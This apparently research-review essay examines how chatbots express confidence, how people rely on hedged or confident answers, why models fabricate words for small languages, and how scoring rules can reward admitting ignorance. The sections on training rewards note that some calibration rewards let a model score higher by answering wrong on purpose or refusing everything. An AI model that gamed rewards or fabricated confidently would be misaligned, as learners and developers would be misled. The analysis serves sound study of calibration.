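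The models ranked phrases by confidence in a fairly consistent order across question sets, but for most models this consistency depended heavily on the sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between the rankings for different question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So whether a chatbot hedges may be more informative than which phrase it chooses. However, an unhedged answer can still be an error that the model makes every time.

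### High scores that fall a little

A model's stated confidence can vary with difficulty and still be far too high. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Grossman and Chen, 2026) asked open models to rate how hard texts were to read and to state, from 1 to 9, how confident they were that human raters would agree.

On a set of English texts for language learners, the model's ratings correlated at about 0.85 with the official levels, and its average confidence was 8.2 out of 9. On passages from Greek language textbooks, its ratings correlated at only about 0.44 with school grade, but its average confidence was still 7.2. The Greek passages covered a narrower range of levels, which makes a high correlation harder to get, but a reader who saw a confidence of 7 would be unlikely to suspect that the ratings were so poor.

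Average confidence was lower outside English, at 7.7 compared with 8.1. The language itself seems to cause part of this drop. When Llama 3.1 rated encyclopedia articles for adults and children, it identified the easier version more often in French than in English (95% against 89%), but its confidence was lower in French (7.6 against 8.0).

Small differences in confidence still helped rank the ratings by accuracy. Eleven collections had human ratings or school grades to compare against. In ten of them, the most confident quarter of the model's ratings matched these better than the least confident quarter did. The exception was Greek history textbooks, where the most confident ratings matched less well.

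A developer with an answer key could use this partial sensitivity, for example by having a speaker check the least confident answers first. It helps a learner much less, because the learner sees a 7 or an 8 without knowing that the model almost never gives a lower number. If the same pattern holds for small languages, a slight drop in stated confidence may hide a large drop in accuracy.

### Local facts and rare programming languages

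Kale's study is closer to the learner's situation because it tests the language of a question separately from the obscurity of its answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered trivia, maths and logic questions in English and in Marathi translation. Marathi is an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. The models also answered 201 questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports, such as which city a politician was touring in 2023.

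On trivia, translation made little difference. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the percentages given after answering stayed at 19% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 8% to 12% for Claude. On the local facts, the ECE was 29% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for Claude. The percentages given before answering were even worse, with ECEs of 42% and 38% respectively.

Confidence stated after answering was also poor at separating correct local answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better on English trivia, at 0.61, so the main effect of obscure facts was to widen the gap between its overall confidence and its accuracy. Claude's AUROC fell further, from 0.70 on English trivia.

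Kale notes that the local questions differed from the translated ones in other ways besides being local, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of obscure facts. News events also differ from grammar because a model can sometimes work out a grammatical form from a rule. Even so, a model that does well on translated trivia in a language may be unreliable on facts that only a few sources in that language record.

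Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers from across the study by type. Those with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and 76% after. This is partly due to the definitions, because annotators looked for facts that the model had "confidently generated" and put openly hedged answers in another category. But the model gave the percentages in response to separate prompts, and they stayed high when it had the chance to reconsider.

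*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, some of which have far less code online than others. The models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy most in rare languages such as COBOL and Ceylon. Lower accuracy would produce some of this gap even if confidence stayed the same. A model that always states 85% is five points overconfident where it gets 80% right and 45 points overconfident where it gets 40% right. The gap misleads the learner whatever its cause, but the result does not show that rarity itself makes models more confident.

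Confidence computed from token probabilities can also exceed accuracy. In Du and colleagues' tests, it exceeded accuracy on knowledge questions by 8.4 points more in Tamil than in English.

### A test for small languages

No published study appears to have measured stated confidence on questions about the words or grammar of a small language. *MlingConf* measured stated confidence, but not on questions about language itself. The test by Arčon and colleagues includes such questions but does not measure confidence.

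A researcher could ask the model for a percentage confidence in the second test and calculate the ECE, Brier score and AUROC for each language. But a model can look well calibrated even if it has no information about the language. Suppose 90% of the world's languages share one value for a feature, and 40% share the most common value for another. If a model always gives the most common value, with 90% and 40% confidence, its confidence will roughly match its accuracy on average and will tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. To rule this out, the researcher should compare languages on the same feature and check whether the model's stated confidence is higher for the languages it gets right.

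Most learners also don't ask multiple-choice questions about typology, so the test should include requests for words and inflected forms, with competent speakers judging the answers. It should include some questions about words or rules that do not exist. Asking equivalent questions in Spanish would help show how much of any miscalibration comes from sparse data. The researcher should also record what the chatbot writes when nobody asks for its confidence, since that is what most learners will see.

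A test also needs enough questions in each language. With 100 questions, half of them answered correctly, a measured AUROC of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.11 in either direction, so it could be due to chance. With 400 questions, the margin would shrink to about 0.06. The atlas behind Arčon and colleagues' test covers too few features per language to supply 400 questions, so most of the extra questions would have to come from speakers.

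## How do people read an AI's expressions of doubt?

People generally trust an answer less when it begins with "I'm not sure". This protects them only if such answers are wrong more often than others, and people who never see the correct answers can't find out whether they are. In experiments with human advisers, people in this position followed whoever sounded more confident, whether or not the advice was right.

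### Why overconfidence can pay

Suppose two chatbots each get six in ten verb forms right in a small language. One states every form as a fact, and the other adds "probably" when its confidence is low. A learner who later saw the correct forms would soon prefer the second chatbot. If 14 of its 20 "probably" answers turned out to be right, the learner would also know that "probably" meant about a 70% chance of being right. A learner who never sees the correct forms cannot work this out. For that learner, "probably" could mean 40% or 90%, and the first chatbot seems to know more, although it makes just as many mistakes.

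The first chatbot's developer loses nothing from this overconfidence and may gain users. A company could produce it unintentionally by keeping whichever style of answer users rate higher, because users who can't see the errors may rate confident answers above accurate ones.

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. After a car repair, for example, the customer knows that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. A verb form from a chatbot is harder to judge than the repair, because the learner may not even find out whether it is correct.

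*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of AI in markets for credence goods, describes two possible remedies. Verifiability lets buyers confirm which service the expert performed, and liability obliges the expert to solve their problem. Reputation can also keep sellers honest, but the human experts in the experiment could not build one. All three remedies are weak for the learner. The learner can see which form the chatbot gave but not whether it is right, and the chatbot's reputation suffers only if someone discovers the error.

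The comparison is limited because, in the economists' usual case, the expert knows what the customer needs and may cheat. A chatbot may have no reliable way to tell that its verb is wrong, so better incentives alone would not make its expressions of doubt accurate.

### Confident and cautious human advisers

Confident people can lose credibility when others discover their errors. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this. In one, described in The Psychologist, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, the confident witness seemed more credible than the uncertain one. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible.

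In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy. Young children may not use that evidence. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults discredited poorly calibrated sources but children aged five and six did not.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when the evidence is missing. In their second study, 377 participants, mostly students, estimated five people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100.

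Each fictional adviser was either highly confident (about 95%) or not (about 30%) and gave either five correct estimates or five wrong ones. The researchers measured persuasiveness by how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

| Did participants learn whether the advice was right? | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
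|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, after each photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| No | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

When participants received feedback, an adviser's accuracy clearly affected how much weight they gave the advice, but confidence did not. Without feedback, they relied on confidence instead. They moved almost all the way towards a confident adviser's estimate, even if it was 20 to 40 pounds off, and gave less weight to a cautious adviser who was right every time. A learner could similarly leave a chatbot that honestly expresses doubt for one that doesn't.

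A third group could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to find out how accurate the advice was. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. An adviser's overconfidence therefore also made people less likely to discover that the advice was less accurate than it sounded. A learner who could check a chatbot's answer by writing to a speaker of the language has less reason to do so if the chatbot sounds sure.

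Relying on confidence makes sense if confident sources usually know more, but this has often been a poor assumption for language models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that when models were prompted to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The best recent models do better on many subjects, but not on the obscure local facts in Kale's tests.

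### What people think the model knows

Sah and colleagues' advisers kept the same level of confidence throughout, but a chatbot's confidence can vary from answer to answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that variation users notice. Across their main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

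The models' internal confidence, computed from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. They also generally overestimated how often the models were right. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not detectably better at judging the answers.

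Longer explanations increased participants' confidence without helping them spot errors. The researchers compared long explanations, short ones, and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, a difference that chance could explain. A chatbot that invents a verb may therefore make it more convincing by adding a paragraph on its history.

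*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, and that their trust falls when they check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources and self-contradictory explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. A learner can notice a contradiction without knowing the language being taught, but reading a cited grammar book takes some training, and the only copy may be in a distant library.

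Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording so that an answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose clearly with each step. The researchers then kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates in this subset were better calibrated than those of people who had read the ordinary explanations, and they better separated right answers from wrong ones. This analysis reused existing data and did not test new participants, but it suggests that people can use graded doubt if it follows a good signal of whether the answer is right.

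However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell which answers were doubtful but knew too little to find better ones. A learner would likewise have good reason to avoid a verb form but no other form to use. The signal also tends to be worse in languages with less text, and even wording that matched it perfectly would pass on its weaknesses.

### Doubt on right and wrong answers alike

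The influential experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to show that even random hedging helps. The researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt. Participants could follow links and search the web.

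| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording produced statistically significant differences from the group without hedges. An additional analysis suggested that accuracy rose because participants accepted fewer wrong answers.

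But the hedges could not have shown participants which answers were wrong, because right answers were just as likely to be hedged. Someone with no other information would have accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate and scored about 50%, with or without hedges. The improvement must have come from what participants knew or looked up. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A hedge also prompts the learner of a small language to check the answer, but that learner has no source to check it against.

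The experiment also gives a measure of the incentive problem. First-person hedges helped participants answer more accurately but made them less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges).

A warning attached to every answer is the extreme case of doubt that falls on right and wrong answers alike. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a hedged answer is wrong:

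$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})=\frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})\;P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge})}$$

Suppose a chatbot gives a learner ten verb forms, four of them wrong. If it hedges three of the wrong forms and one right one, 75% of the hedged forms are wrong, compared with about 17% of the others, so the learner knows which forms to trust less. If it hedges all ten, the hedges don't help the learner separate right forms from wrong ones, and the chance that any given form is wrong stays at 40%.

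A constant warning can still correct a learner's impression of how often the AI is wrong. Someone who expected one error in ten may start to expect four in ten and become more cautious, as learners apparently did in Li and colleagues' follow-up study. But learners who can't tell the right forms from the wrong ones will be more cautious about both.

### Percentages and shaded words

A percentage can show finer differences in uncertainty than a phrase, but people may not use it well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people with university degrees eight medical questions of the same kind, again with an AI that was right half the time. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second saw one uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw words shaded according to their token probabilities.

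None of the three displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and did fewer web searches.

The researchers did not limit the study to questions where the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate, and they note that such estimates are often overconfident. The result is therefore not evidence against showing a percentage that reliably identifies errors. It does suggest that people can treat a detailed display of unreliable estimates as a substitute for checking. Such a display may also give a learner who cannot check the false impression that the chatbot has already checked.

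### Hedges aimed at errors

The participants in both medical experiments could look things up. Steyvers and colleagues told participants in their trivia experiments not to search, which is closer to the learner's situation. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) came closer still in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* by hiding what the AI had done.

The new study used recordings of a person and GPT-4.1 solving a puzzle together. The person could see the target pattern and described which piece to place. The AI chose from 24 similar-looking pieces, which the person could not see. The study asked 210 people to take that person's place, judge whether the AI had picked the right piece, and say whether they would accept the move. Only about 36% of the AI's moves were right.

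Participants who saw only the AI's original messages accepted 79% of the right moves and 78% of the wrong ones. They could not tell right moves from wrong ones and assumed that most were right. For a second group, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, which participants could compare with the instruction. A third group saw these descriptions plus hedges. The researchers knew the answers and had hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. This group accepted only 36% of the wrong moves, close to the 30% accepted by people who could see the board.

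No chatbot can place its hedges that accurately. In a fourth group, the hedges appeared whenever the model's stated uncertainty was high. 69% of the moves hedged this way were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong. Participants in this group accepted fewer right moves than those given only the description, but they did not accept significantly fewer wrong ones.

The table compares these hedges with the displays in the medical experiment. Each cell shows the share of answers or moves that people accepted, first without the signal and then with it. For the puzzle, the baseline is the group that saw only descriptions.

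| Signal | Study | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |
| Shaded words | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| Hedges on wrong moves only | Poelitz and colleagues | 79% → 74% | 57% → 36% |
| Hedges from the model's own uncertainty | Poelitz and colleagues | 79% → 60% | 57% → 50% |

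People clearly accepted fewer errors only when the researchers had placed the hedges themselves. The two studies differ too much to show whether scores or words work better, but the hedges in the puzzle study had the same wording, so the difference came from where they were placed.

In separate tests, the model's uncertainty rose when instructions were vague. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the model made many more errors, often choosing a lookalike, and its uncertainty barely changed. This failure may also affect grammar, where a regular verb form that doesn't exist is a similar lookalike.

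Even this study does not isolate how hedges affect people who cannot check at all. Every participant who saw hedges also saw descriptions, and someone who had asked for a pink piece could reject a blue one without any hedge. A learner who meets an unknown verb has nothing to compare it with. Participants also judged recordings, so accepting a wrong move did them no harm.

### Refusals

None of these experiments measured what happens when an AI refuses to answer, but the direct effect can be estimated, because nobody can accept an answer that the AI doesn't give. The hedges based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty were attached to 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Participants accepted 41% of the wrong moves and 49% of the right ones, so withholding all 42 would have prevented the equivalent of about 12 accepted errors, but also about 6 accepted right moves.

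A refusal thus protects people who would ignore a hedge, but also takes away right answers that they would have used. It is unknown whether refusals also make people trust the remaining answers more. A learner who sees a chatbot decline some questions may reasonably conclude that it knows the rest. In the puzzle, people who saw hedges based on the model's uncertainty accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, while the group that saw only descriptions accepted 56% of the same moves. That difference is small and may be due to chance, and the perfectly targeted hedges did not have this effect. But if refusals did increase trust in the remaining answers, any errors among them would do more harm.

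### The same words in different languages

People also give a hedge more or less weight depending on the language it is in. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

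Participants relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers often use phrases like "I think" as a matter of style, so these phrases are a weaker guide to how sure the speaker is. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, but this did not make its readers safer.

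Rathi and colleagues combined these figures with the models' error rates. In English, 11.3% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong. If people rely on 66% of such answers, about 7.5% of them would be both wrong and believed. In Japanese, the same calculation gives 11.7%. The calculation assumes that people react to exam answers as they do to geography answers, and that they can't tell which are wrong.

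They also note that people tend to rely even more on answers with no expression of confidence than on answers that express strong confidence. Leaving out words like "certainly" therefore does little to make a chatbot sound less confident.

The study covered only widely spoken languages, and Rathi and colleagues expect that the risks may differ in low-resource ones. A beginner taught in English would probably interpret the chatbot's hedges as other readers of English do, but may not recognize hedges in the language being taught.

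## Why do models guess, and how can a reward make admitting ignorance pay?

Learning to predict text pushes a model to make up answers about facts it has rarely or never seen. Most tests then give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the model's score. Developers can change this by taking points off for wrong answers or by scoring the confidence a model states. But a badly chosen reward can teach a model to refuse every question or to answer wrongly on purpose.

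### Why predicting text produces invented words

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often a base model fabricates certain kinds of facts. Their proof starts from an estimate of how much the training text leaves out.

Suppose the text contains 10,000 statements that each give the word for something in a small language, and 3,000 of them give a word that appears nowhere else. If we shuffle the statements, the last one has a 30% chance of giving a word that none of the others give. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 30% chance of giving a word that is not yet in the text. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

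Training pushes a base model to match the source of its training text. The facts in that text make up about 70% of the source, so a model that only repeated them would give them too much probability. To match the source, the model has to put about 30% of its probability on statements that weren't in the text. It can't distinguish true from false among these, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements.

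Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur in the source, on average, with the same probability. This differs from agreement between confidence and accuracy. A teacher that says "I don't know" about every unseen word can be honest about its confidence, but it no longer matches its training text, which seldom contains admissions of ignorance.

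In its simplest form, the result holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{fabrication rate}\;\ge\; s-M-\frac{300F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here *s* is the share of the *n* training statements whose fact appears only once, and *M* measures how far the model is from calibration. *F* is the number of true facts and *H* the number of plausible falsehoods. In the example, *s* is 0.30 and 7/√10,000 is 0.07. With 100,000 falsehoods for every fact, the term with *F* and *H* is 0.003. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore fabricate at least 23% of its statements about words. If *M* were 0.10, the minimum would fall to 13%.

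The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true and that its statements are independent samples from an unchanging source. It also assumes that the facts are what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary, meaning that the text gives no hint about which unseen statements are more likely to be true. They also show that the limit cannot be much higher, because a nearly calibrated model can keep its fabrication rate at or below *s*.

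In the 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also argue that training tends to produce calibration in this sense because correcting a simple miscalibration would reduce the loss, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' argument.

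The extended theorem is of little use for small collections of text, because its lower bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, this term is about 0.015. With 10,000, it is about 0.90, far more than the 0.30 in the example, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A model trained on little text may still fabricate a great deal, but this proof doesn't establish that.

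### Why vocabulary fits better than regular grammar

A verb's stem is usually an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. Exceptions include loanwords that resemble their English source and words shared with a related language.

A regular ending is much easier to learn. If the same plural ending appears on 500 nouns, the model has 500 examples of one rule, even if each plural occurs only once. The theorem that links many once-seen forms to a high rate of fabrication doesn't apply here, because the model can use the rule to judge which unseen plurals are likely to be right. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about arithmetic, where a model can learn to judge inequalities nobody has written down before.

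OpenAI's paper covers both cases by using the base model to classify statements as valid or wrong. The statements are an equal mix of true ones and randomly chosen errors, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it generates text is then at least about twice its error rate when it classifies this mix. For example, if it misclassifies 10% of a mix of correct and incorrect plurals, at least about 20% of the plurals it generates will be wrong. The exact lower bound subtracts two terms, which are small when the model is well calibrated and each question has many possible wrong answers.

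Many questions about grammar combine a rule with arbitrary facts. Suppose 90% of nouns take the regular plural ending and nothing marks the rest as exceptions. A model that applies the rule to nouns whose plurals it has never seen will be wrong 10% of the time. That is far better than its record on unseen words, but the learner can't tell which plurals are wrong. The invented Irish verb form *shraitheamar* had a regular ending, but the model was wrong about the arbitrary fact of whether Irish has a verb with that stem.

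A learner may also meet more errors than the theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it, but a learner is more likely to ask about words missing from the dictionary, which are probably rarer in the training text.

Models can make mistakes for other reasons, even where few facts appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that most books and articles appear there several times, so their theory does not explain why models have invented references. Models may have done so because they could not store so many facts.

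### Tests of the theory and objections to it

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using very simple models that predict each item only from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which lowers the minimum rate of invention the theory predicts, so the 50% rate is consistent with the theory.

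They then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of them reduced fabrication by up to 40%. Their experiments also included language models fine-tuned on short biographies, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, but this result suggests that they might do better to repeat some reliable text in a small language. Repetition makes a model more likely to produce facts from its training text, but it cannot teach the model a word that the text lacks.

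In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They show that, under assumptions similar to Kalai and Vempala's, a model that innovates almost certainly fabricates too, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps prevent fabrication only if the model also stops generating such statements.

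A language teacher has to produce new sentences all the time, but this result is more relevant to unfamiliar words than to new combinations of familiar words and rules. The framework counts a statement as true only if it can occur in the source of the training text, and it treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. A correct new sentence might therefore count as a fabrication just because the source would never contain it.

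OpenAI disputes some critics' conclusion that language models will always fabricate, saying this is true only of base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid fabricating by answering the questions those tools cover and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but its output would not match ordinary text. A dictionary program for a small language could work this way, although it could not hold a conversation.

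### Why guessing wins on tests

After learning to predict text, a model goes through further training that could teach it to admit ignorance. OpenAI argues that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

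Suppose two models can each define 60 of the 100 words on a vocabulary test. The first answers "I don't know" for the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of the 40 right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, even though it gave the user 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

OpenAI examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but an answer with fabrications can still score higher than an admission of ignorance. A few tests for fabrication won't help much if developers mostly choose and advertise models by their scores on the popular tests. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, since a model whose search finds nothing still scores more by guessing. Searches would often find nothing in a language with few published texts.

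According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, it is not a new idea that training and testing reward guessing. OpenAI's paper cites earlier work on the weakness of right-or-wrong grading. It adds a proof linking fabrication to the ability to judge statements, and a proposal to change the main tests instead of adding more tests for fabrication.

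A bigger gap is that OpenAI's paper does not measure how much the tests influence training. Vempala, one of its authors, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. The algebra shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from competition over those scores.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that telling models about a penalty for wrong answers did little to change their behaviour. They gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in maths, medicine and science. The prompts allowed the models to abstain and set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong would average 0.9 − 10 = −9.1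 points per question under the largest penalty, while one that always abstains would score zero. Newer models may respond better, but this result suggests that the penalty has to be part of training.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

Early attempts to teach models to admit ignorance used written examples. *R-Tuning* (2023) fine-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to express uncertainty about answers they did not know. In the main version, the model still gave an answer, while in another it replaced the answer with a refusal such as "I do not know the answer". Such examples show a model how to admit ignorance, but they don't penalize wrong answers. Making the model more or less cautious also requires new examples.

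A penalty lets developers set this level directly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

$$p-L(1-p)=p(1+L)-L$$

The expected reward for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The model must be more than 50% likely to be right when *L* = 1, and more than 75% likely when *L* = 3.

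OpenAI proposes stating the threshold *t* in each test's instructions and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the same rule in reverse. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Stating the threshold allows a fair comparison between models, since each can adapt to it. OpenAI says the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but considers this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user.

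Consider again the model that is right about four of the five verb forms to which it gives 80% confidence, and two of the five to which it gives 40%. Its total score depends on which forms it gives:

| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Gives all ten | Gives only the five 80% forms | Abstains on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | −14 | −1 | 0 |

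With no penalty, the model does best to guess. With a penalty of 1 or 3, it does best to give only the forms it is surer of. With a penalty of 5, it does best to give no forms, even though four of the five it could give are right.

A penalty can make a model use whatever ability it has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model with 60% confidence in all ten forms has no such ability, so the penalty only determines whether it should give all ten (when *L* is 1) or none (when *L* is 3).

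### Scoring the stated confidence

A model can also state how confident it is in each answer and earn a reward for accurate confidence. A scoring rule is proper if the best expected score comes from reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule, but if it is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a point for a right answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence *q*. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

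$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The best report is therefore the true probability, which earns an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose a model is choosing between two verb forms, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance. If it reports these chances as its confidence, its expected reward is 0.36 for the first form and 0.09 for the second. If it claims 90% confidence in the first form, its expected reward for that form falls to 0.27.

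Some rewards that combine accuracy and calibration can give a model a higher score for a deliberate error than for an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which ones in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table applies four of the rewards they discuss to honest attempts at an answer and to a deliberately wrong answer. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, adds ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one.

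| Reward | Honest answer, 60% likely to be right | Honest answer, 30% likely to be right | Deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Minus squared error only | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | −0.31 | 0 |

Only the reward in the first row always makes an honest attempt worthwhile. Doubling the weight on calibration makes a deliberate error score higher than an honest answer that is less than 50% likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, this happens below about 65%. This flaw especially affects small languages, because a model will often be less than 50% sure of a word.

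Tan and colleagues also show that a safe confidence reward can come from combining many tests with different abstention thresholds. A model that states 70% confidence in effect answers on every test with a threshold below 70% and abstains on the rest. Giving each threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*) produces exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use:

$$\text{right: }\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2\qquad\text{wrong: }-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2$$

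Half of the total weight falls on thresholds below about 29%, where even a weak guess is worth making. A learner who cannot check the answers would probably prefer more weight on high thresholds. One of Tan and colleagues' alternatives weights all thresholds equally, giving *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The table compares the expected rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

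| Stated confidence | Correctness minus squared error | Equal weight on all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.27 | −0.02 |

Squared error penalizes overstating confidence by 30 points as much as understating it by 30. With equal weights, the penalty for overstating is more than three times the penalty for understating. Under both rewards, the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, but if training leaves some error in the model's confidence, equal weights should tend to leave it too cautious instead of too sure.

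### How training applies a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers training questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Damani et al. and Mohamadi et al. both use methods that compare several answers to the same question.

Suppose a model answers a question about a verb eight times. Three answers are right, four are wrong and one is "I don't know". If right answers earn a point and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.375. The wrong answers and "I don't know" are equally far below the average, so training discourages them equally. If each wrong answer loses a point, the average falls to −0.125. "I don't know" is now slightly above average, so training makes it more likely. The wrong answers are far below average and become less likely.

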